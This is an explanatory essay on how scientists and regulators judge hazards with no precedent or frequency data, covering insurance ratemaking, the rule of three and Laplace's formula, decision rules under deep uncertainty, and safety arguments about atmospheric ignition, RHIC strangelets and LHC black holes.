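# Making decisions about hazards with no precedent and no frequency data

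## What can be known about a hazard that has never happened

A hazard without precedent is a possible harm that has never occurred, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. No nuclear explosion has set the atmosphere on fire, and no particle collider has destroyed the Earth. Nobody has yet built a mirror bacterium, a cell made from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Scientists and governments have still had to decide whether the nuclear test, the collider and the mirror bacteria research should go ahead. They faced the same difficulty with the first transfers of genes between species, the first nuclear power stations, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They face it now with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

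Decisions about unprecedented hazards lack frequency data, which are counts of how often an event has happened in a known number of comparable trials or years. People usually rely heavily on such counts to manage danger, as in car insurance.

### How an insurer gets a rate

An insurer starts with exposure, the amount of activity it covers. One car insured for twelve months is one car year. *Ratemaking* (McClenahan, 2001), a textbook chapter for actuaries, gives the example of an insurer with 814 claims over 32,458 car years, which is a frequency of 25.08 claims per 1,000 car years. Severity is the average cost of a claim, and frequency times severity is the expected loss per car year, or "pure premium". If the average claim cost $2,990, the pure premium would be about $75. Another example in the chapter starts from a pure premium of $75, adds $12.50 of fixed expenses, and divides by 0.775,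 because 17.5% of the final price goes on expenses that rise with the price and 5% on profit and contingencies. The final price is $112.90.

The insurer can do all this without knowing which drivers will crash, though it takes some judgement. A 1999 Rolls-Royce and a 1989 Chevrolet each count as one car year, but nobody expects them to cost the same to insure, so insurers sort cars and drivers into classes. McClenahan warns readers not to mistake the precision of the resulting price for accuracy.

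An insurer assessing a new hazard may lack any of four things. The event may never have happened, so there are no claims to count. There may be no comparable trials, and so no equivalent of car years. The mechanism of harm may be unknown. The list of possible outcomes may be incomplete, so the insurer cannot calculate an average severity.

We can lack one kind of knowledge about a hazard and still have the rest. An airline that has never had a fatal crash can still count its flights. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on risk analysis for AI, gives the example of liver damage from new medicines. Doctors know well what it looks like and how much harm it does, and lack only the probability that a particular drug at a particular dose will cause it. We know much less about the hazards of the first run of a new kind of experiment.

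### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gives the standard account of what is lost without frequency data. It uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. For example, a nearly constant share of bottles burst in champagne cellars, so the producer treats the loss as a cost of business, like wages. Similarly, no one can say which house will burn, but fire losses across thousands of houses are steady enough for insurers to charge for them.

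Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do calculations and will reach some degree of confidence. But the situation is so nearly unique that too few others like it exist to tabulate, and Knight thought it meaningless to speak of the "real" probability that the manufacturer has judged wrongly.

He did not think the boundary was sharp. Nothing is completely unique, and anyone can assemble a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely. For unprecedented hazards, the choice of class can determine the answer before anyone counts the cases. A planned release of a new organism, for example, could be classed with laboratory experiments, which have almost never caused a catastrophe, or with introductions of foreign species, which have a far worse record.

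Knight also conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct in a single decision, because people express their opinion as odds and act on it. Defenders of putting a probability on everything start roughly from that concession, and much of economics adopted their view. The economist John Kay, in SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, complains that modern finance and macroeconomics use "risk" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, and he and Mervyn King blame this for policy errors.

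Farber (2022), *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, describes an experiment with two urns. One holds half red balls and half blue, and the other holds red and blue in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. As a judgment about probabilities this is incoherent, because red and blue cannot both make up less than half of the second urn. Farber thinks the reluctance makes more sense outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation give completely different predictions, it may be that nobody understands the situation and the truth lies outside both models, as it would if the urn also held green balls.

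Deep uncertainty, the broader modern term, covers situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the full list of outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Philosophers often make finer distinctions. The article *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "uncertainty" for cases where people know the possible outcomes but have no usable probabilities for them, and "ignorance" for cases where they do not know all the outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues class frontier AI as a case of ignorance because it may cause harms that nobody has imagined.

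### How little a clean record proves

People often answer worries about a new activity by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. Statisticians can say fairly precisely how much evidence of safety that record provides.

Suppose people have carried out an activity n times without harm, and each trial independently has the same unknown chance p of causing the harm. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For large n, this value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" gives a risk bound, which is a figure that the probability is argued not to exceed, rather than an estimate of the probability itself. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

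In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for this estimate. He assumed that, before any trials, every value of the unknown chance from zero to one is equally likely. He then reweighted those values by how well each fits the record, and averaged them. If something has happened n times in a row, the chance that it happens again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the next trial breaks the run is 1/(n + 2). Adding one imaginary harmful trial and one imaginary safe trial to the record gives the same result. After 1,000 safe trials, the formula puts the chance of harm on the next trial at 1/1,002, or just under 0.1%.

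These numbers may be reassuring for a minor harm, but not for a catastrophe. Lowering the rule-of-three bound to one in a million takes three million trials in which the event never occurs.

The two figures also differ by a factor of three on identical data, and the spread can be much wider. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used to make scans clearer causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three allows a reaction rate of up to 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. Laplace's formula gives about 0.6%. The paper instead starts with an expected reaction rate equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the true rate is under 0.75%, and arrives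 at 0.022%.

When the count is zero, the answer depends heavily on what people assumed beforehand. Laplace's seemingly neutral starting point puts half the probability on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a new contrast agent.

Choosing the highest figure out of caution can make a risk look smaller. Winkler and colleagues give the example of co-author Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate would have made a false alarm seem more likely and put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. With their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, the researchers put it at about 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out another problem: when analysts combine several rule-of-three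 figures, the pessimism compounds and the result is no longer a 95% bound.

A more basic question about any count of zero is whether anyone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the study followed, and for how long. A study that follows patients for five years can miss an injury that takes ten years to appear.

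These methods require some comparable trials. Before the first trial, n is zero, so the rule of three's upper bound, 3/n, is undefined, and the exact calculation behind the rule excludes no rate. Laplace's formula gives a probability of one half for any untried activity, whether a new recipe or a new bomb, so it doesn't help in deciding about either.

The derivation also assumes that p is the same in every trial, so it fails when trials grow more dangerous. Suppose the danger rises in proportion to the trial number, so that the thousandth trial is a thousand times as risky as the first. Then 1,000 clean trials bound the risk of the next one at about 0.6%, twice the figure for a constant p. If the danger instead doubles with each trial, they put no limit on the risk of the next one. The record is identical in both cases, so anyone scaling up a technology step by step has to learn from another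 source how fast the danger is growing.

### What can stand in for a count

Knowing how something works can provide evidence that counting past events cannot. From 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace calculated the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

When frequency data are missing, people have used six main substitutes:

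- Physical theory lets scientists calculate whether a process can happen at all, and under what conditions.
- Component failure rates let engineers combine the records of pumps, valves and switches into a failure rate for a whole plant that has never failed.
- Natural analogues are events that resemble the proposed activity closely enough to learn from, as volcanic eruptions resemble a plan to put reflecting particles into the upper air.
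- Small-scale tests let researchers try a reduced or contained version and see whether the harm appears.
- Expert judgement gives a probability straight from the people who know the subject best, which is what Knight called an estimate.
- Scenarios are detailed accounts of how the harm might come about, from which analysts can work out the damage without first agreeing how likely it is.

American terrorism insurance provides an example of the last of these. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2024 data request in which a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers from a hypothetical car bomb. The bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in the car and a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had taken place, so the exercise produces an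 estimate of severity but no frequency to multiply it by.

American regulators have also had to work with possible outcomes but no probabilities. The White House budget office told agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios when they could not say how likely each one was, in guidance that was nearly twenty years old when Farber quoted it in 2022. He complains that it gave agencies almost no advice on how to build the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards.

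### Three ways to decide

That last question has three broad answers. The precautionary approach is to restrict an activity that might plausibly cause severe harm, without waiting for proof. The expected-value approach is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The robust approach is to choose an option that does acceptably across many plausible futures, rather than the best one for a single forecast.

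An invented case shows how they differ. A new activity is either harmless or harmful, and nobody knows which. The decision-maker can go ahead, run a staged trial that gives up some of the benefit but limits the damage, or hold off. The right-hand columns show regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. The units are arbitrary.

| Option | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if harmful | Worst payoff | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
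|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged trial | +80 | −50 | −50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A precautionary decision-maker might look only at the worst payoff of each option and choose the option whose worst payoff is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Here the worst payoffs are −1,000, −50 and 0, so the choice is to hold. The rule needs no probabilities or numerical payoffs, only a ranking of the outcomes. But if the staged trial's worst payoff were −1 instead of −50, the choice would still be to hold, giving up a possible gain of 80 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", especially where precaution is expensive.

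Someone who wants a robust choice might compare regrets. If the activity is harmless, going ahead is best at 100, so the staged trial has a regret of 100 − 80 = 20 and holding has a regret of 100. If it is harmful, holding is best at 0, so going ahead has a regret of 1,000 and the staged trial has a regret of 50. The staged trial has the smallest maximum regret, at 50. This rule also needs no probabilities, but it does need payoffs in real numbers because regrets are calculated by subtraction. The pairing of rules with approaches is loose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether maximin or the regret rule better expresses precaution.

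The expected-value approach needs p, the probability that the activity is harmful. The three totals are:

- Go ahead: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Staged trial: 80(1 − p) − 50p = 80 − 130p
- Hold: 0

Going ahead beats the staged trial when 100 − 1,100p is more than 80 − 130p, which is when p is below about 2.1%. The staged trial beats holding when 80 − 130p is more than 0, which is when p is below about 61.5%. Above that, holding is best.

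The middle band, where the staged trial is the best choice, is wide. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both choose the staged trial, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Smaller differences matter near the band's lower edge of 2.1%, because an estimate of 1% means going ahead and 3% means the staged trial. The choice of statistic matters there too. If going ahead is one more trial of a kind that has never caused harm, Laplace's estimate drops below 2.1% after 47 trials, while the rule-of-three bound does so only after about 145. Between those two numbers, the same record supports either choice, depending on which statistic is used.

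The staged trial does well here because the −50 is based on the assumption that the harm would stay small and appear early. If even a small trial could cause the full loss of 1,000, holding would have the smallest maximum regret, and going ahead would have a higher expected value than the staged trial unless the harm were certain. Whether a small trial can contain the harm depends on the mechanism, which people have to work out, or at least guess, before they can fill in the table.

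## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: limits on risk drawn from physics

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to work out how an explosion might ignite the atmosphere before they could test one. A nuclear explosion makes the surrounding air extremely hot, and in a hot enough gas, nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If nitrogen nuclei fused near the bomb and released enough energy to make nitrogen in the next layer of air fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Testing a smaller bomb first would not have been a safe trial, because nothing would limit how far such a reaction spread.

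### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller at Los Alamos set out the case against atmospheric ignition in an August 1946 report. The report came a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test, so the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail.

The three checked whether each newly heated region of air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy, since the reaction can spread only if it does. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate as they pass close to nuclei, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. Where the three lacked measurements, they made assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. Even so, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting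 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses outweighed the gains at every temperature.

The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and the three physicists wanted better measurements of the reaction. They also conceded a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way. In October 1945 Teller had told his colleague Enrico Fermi that the risk was greater at the first test, in July, than it would be with a later hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Later work resolved most of the uncertainty. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

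None of this yields a probability, but the story includes a famous one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists. Compton reportedly said he had decided to call off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. In 2000 he had asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime work, about it. Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

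As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he may really have thought that a risk of this size was just about acceptable in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together to study matter at extreme temperatures. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but started a new scare. His published comment raised another possibility, the strangelet, and although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", the press picked up the idea.

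Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark, and a strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of it. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, quickly dismissed black holes, because gravity in a RHIC collision falls short of the strength needed by a factor of at least 10²². They spent most of their effort on strangelets. In Kent's count, a disaster needs five things to be true:

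1. Strange matter is stable. Searches have found none, and rough calculations make stability unlikely but not impossible.
2. Strangelets can be negatively charged. Theory strongly favours a positive charge, and a positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in.
3. The collider can make one. Strangelets are cold and dense, and the collisions are very hot, so physicists have compared this to making an ice cube in a furnace.
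4. The strangelet survives the collisions that bring it to rest.
5. It then absorbs nuclei one after another, turning negative again each time, until it has consumed the Earth.

Kent notes that physicists generally find the case against the first three convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if those three held. Jaffe and colleagues agreed that they knew of no absolute barrier to the growth of a dangerous strangelet.

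For the third condition, the physicists could calculate a probability by combining separate factors, much as engineers calculate a reactor's failure rate from its parts. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron made a clump about fifty times rarer. They assumed that each strange quark made it five times rarer again. Clumps of two particles form in roughly every collision. A negative strangelet of 20 particles needs 18 more, and 22 strange quarks, so its chance is about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a total probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The physicists considered this a generous overestimate, though it assumes that collisions at RHIC behave like those at lower energies.

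### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

The panel also had evidence that depended less on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. Iron nuclei among them have struck iron in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times at energies comparable to those of older accelerators. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would have turned into strange matter by now.

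Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a weakness in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light and would probably break up before it stopped. Two beams meeting head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, where it would survive. The Moon may therefore never have been exposed to a danger that the collider would create.

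They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A slow strangelet made in such a collision would drift until a forming star swept it up, and it would eventually destroy the star in something like a supernova. Galaxies have only a few supernovae per thousand years. From that rate they calculated that a single gold collision has less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a slow strangelet. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives an upper bound of 2 in 100 million.

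This argument also has a loophole. A strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth of a second or somewhat longer could come to rest in the laboratory and start growing, but in space it would decay long before any star formed. Kent (2000) collected several such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, and noted that none weakens the theoretical case against strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that, on worst-case assumptions, no purely empirical limit is fully satisfactory.

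The table gives the bounds for ten years of running. The last column shows each bound multiplied by six billion, roughly the world's population at the time.

| Source | Evidence | Upper bound on the probability of disaster | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
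| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | none | no limit |
| Dar and colleagues | Stars, if the Earth's destruction is fast | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues | Stars, if it takes up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

The Moon case closest to the actual experiment gives no bound. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row, because they thought that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is heavy enough to make them.

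### The reassurances and Kent's objection

The figures for the Moon come from a revised version of the panel's report. In the first version, the bounds were about ten times weaker, and the panel wrote that limits of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel also said that the bound from Dar and colleagues was 10⁸ times lower than safety required, but a risk 10⁸ times larger than that bound of 2 in 100 million would mean almost certain destruction. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the limit they had derived, a run of that length would be expected to destroy the Earth once.

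Kent later guessed that the panel went wrong by treating strong evidence against a near-certain disaster at RHIC as strong evidence of safety. If a disaster were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have put at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the chance of the Moon surviving that is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. The revised bounds also allow for one expected strangelet. Using the 95% standard behind the rule of three would mean allowing for three, which would make each of the Moon bounds three times weaker.

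After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent believes the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old text.

Kent's main objection concerns the last column of the table. People run risks larger than 2 in 100 million every day, but this one applies to everyone at once. He thinks nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that society should regard an equivalent chance of killing everyone as at least as bad. Álvaro de Rújula, who derived the bound based on stars with two colleagues, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

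The multiplication is correct, but 120 is not a forecast, because the bounds are upper limits on the risk and not estimates of it. Kent says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. The bounds in the first and third rows of the table differ by a factor of 500,000 for the same machine, so they mostly reflect how much physics the authors were willing to assume. Kent's test is to ask whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk equalled the bound. If not, the bound is not reassuring enough by itself, and the case for safety needs further support.

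He also proposed a limit based on British radiation policy for nuclear waste sites, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below one in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people, which gives five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing by six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a disaster that kills everyone. If future generations count too, and a population of ten billion, each living for a century, lasts another billion years, the loss is 10¹⁷ lives and the limit falls to about 10⁻²² per year. The strongest bound in the table, 2 × 10⁻¹² per year, is 2,000 times higher than even the more lenient limit.

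Kent accepts that benefits could justify some risk, but points out that this is a different argument from calling the risk negligible. Some policymakers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and at Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would permit an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at roughly one in a billion per year. He sees no reason why an unavoidable danger should justify an avoidable one. His own limit is hard to apply because nobody could show by observation alone that a new experiment met it, so the decision would still depend on how far to trust theory.

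### Survivors always see a clean record

Arguments from past survival have a further weakness. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would find that their own region had been spared.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model of this effect. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humans would have survived it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it happened, given that we exist, is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P at one half and Q at one tenth, this is about 9%, so our own history makes the catastrophe look much rarer than it is. If nobody could have survived, Q is zero and the calculated chance is zero whatever P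 was, so the record contains no information about the danger.

One remedy is to use evidence from objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets of the solar system still have their normal masses, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old, so black holes and strangelets are not consuming them at any great rate. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, the third danger that the Brookhaven panel considered. Empty space might be in a state that a violent enough collision could tip into a lower-energy one, and the change would spread at the speed of light. We could never see it happen elsewhere, because the change would reach us at the same moment as the light from it. The panel relied on about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now, but observer selection undermines that evidence.

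Tegmark and Bostrom based their argument on when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using models of planet formation, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. They took from the Brookhaven review the estimate that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to set off a disaster, which gave a bound of 10⁻¹² per year for accelerators.

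In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent rejects the argument from dates for most hazards. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so a late formation date gives no information about how often they strike. The objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region before any planet formed there. Tegmark and Bostrom, who credit Kent with spotting loopholes in an earlier version, rely on the dates only for vacuum decay in their extended paper. Kent also argues that, on the most conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000, which would weaken the accelerator bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

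### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Brookhaven panel had thought that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could come close to producing black holes. Within a few years, theorists were exploring the idea that space has extra dimensions in which gravity is much stronger at short distances. If so, CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might produce microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined whether these could harm the Earth. They gave three arguments, each assuming that the previous one had failed.

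The first argument is that the black holes would vanish almost instantly, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that black holes evaporate, and physicists have derived this in several ways. A more general argument from quantum mechanics leads to the same result. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some conservation law forbids it, and no such law would protect these black holes.

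If microscopic black holes made at the LHC were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that collide to form them are charged. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can reach, so they would make the same black holes, and charged ones would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. The black holes could be dangerous only if they lost their charge, since neutral ones made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, while some made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. But the quantum process that removes the charge is closely related to the one that makes black holes evaporate, so it is hard to construct a theory in which they lose their charge but don't evaporate.

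In the third argument, which takes up most of the paper, Giddings and Mangano assume that the black holes are stable and neutral anyway, and calculate how fast they would grow. The rate depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop mattering and gravity becomes normal. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to grow than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the Earth would be in danger while white dwarfs survived. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

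This argument is better than the one from the Moon, partly because we would have survived the destruction of distant white dwarfs, so observer selection does not bias the evidence. The arguments also support each other. If the quantum theory behind Hawking's prediction is wrong, black holes probably can't lose their charge either, and the survival of the Earth and Sun then counts as evidence again.

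### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) asked how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. A safety report gives the probability of disaster assuming that its argument is sound. Argument failure is the possibility that the argument contains an error in its theory, model or calculations.

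Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The disaster happens either with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases. The probability of X and A together is P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Treating the other case in the same way gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

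Assuming that one scientific argument in a thousand is flawed isn't pessimistic. "Probing the Improbable" cites a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. By the paper's count, Dar and colleagues' argument takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument fails with a probability of about 0.3%, far more than the 2-in-100-million bound on risk it is meant to establish.

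Nuclear physicists have made serious errors in high-stakes work. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the bomb's designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that, in the collider debate, advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why accelerators could not make black holes.

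One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the formula gives that a positive probability too. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for colliders, because people can describe a way a collider might cause a disaster, and it could happen only if they switch the machine on.

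Jaffe and colleagues' stronger answer to doubts about their bounds was that they thought theory alone ruled out a disaster, so they did not regard the cosmic-ray evidence as central. For a disaster to happen, several separate theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong, and a loophole in the cosmic-ray evidence would not make strangelets more likely. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that P(X|not A) is tiny. If the chance of disaster were only one in a billion even when the argument is flawed, the second term in the example would shrink to 10⁻¹², and the total would return to about one in a billion.

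So the result can change a thousandfold with a number that, as Ord and colleagues admit, nobody knows how to estimate. For strangelets, a very low value seems reasonable, since if the argument against one of the five conditions is mistaken, the arguments against the other four can still hold. But several of these arguments rely on the same theory of quarks, so they may not fail independently. Jaffe and colleagues described their ability to predict complex phenomena with that theory as imperfect. A physicist can reasonably be convinced that RHIC is safe without being able to show that the risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

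Independent arguments are the best protection against argument failure, since the conclusion is safe unless all of them are wrong. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's three-part case for this reason, but did not think it should settle the question of the LHC's safety. They wanted people outside theoretical physics to help estimate the missing numbers. They also wanted a "red" team to try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue" team made an objective assessment.

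### Who should review the experiment?

Most of the reviewers had some connection to the colliders. Brookhaven's director chose the panel for RHIC, and one of its members had set off the strangelet scare. According to Johnson, a delay at RHIC could have benefited its competitor, CERN. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked in the theory division of CERN, which had its own collider to defend, and Mangano also worked at CERN. Kent, whose paper acknowledges financial support from CERN, argued that institutions should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

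Dar and colleagues published the loophole in the Moon argument themselves, and the Brookhaven panel described the weaknesses of its own bounds. The record doesn't show that insiders hid problems, but outsiders found errors the insiders had missed, particularly in what the numbers meant for the public. The panel knew a great deal about particle physics but had no special training in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

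In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board to review research in fields that might cause a catastrophe, including high-energy physics. The board could forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival, which would take the decision away from the laboratory that wants to run the experiment. It would still depend on physicists to explain the hazard. It would also need to define "undue", and Kent's limits and the asteroid test differ on how much risk is acceptable by a factor of at least a million.

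### What safe running shows

RHIC began its collisions in 2000 and the LHC in 2009, and no disaster has been observed. This record is weak statistical evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 25 years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 12%. More generally, a period of any length without a disaster is compatible with a 95% chance of one in the next period of the same length. Observer selection weakens the evidence further, because nobody would have survived a fatal disaster to record it. Some disasters would also be too slow to notice after two decades. In one case that Giddings and Mangano ruled out, a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

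Running colliders is more informative as a test of the theory. If a collider produced black holes, or harmless positive strangelets, it would show that an early step in the chain was real while the later steps were still in doubt. Kent suggested a cautious programme to check the new physics before the full experiment.

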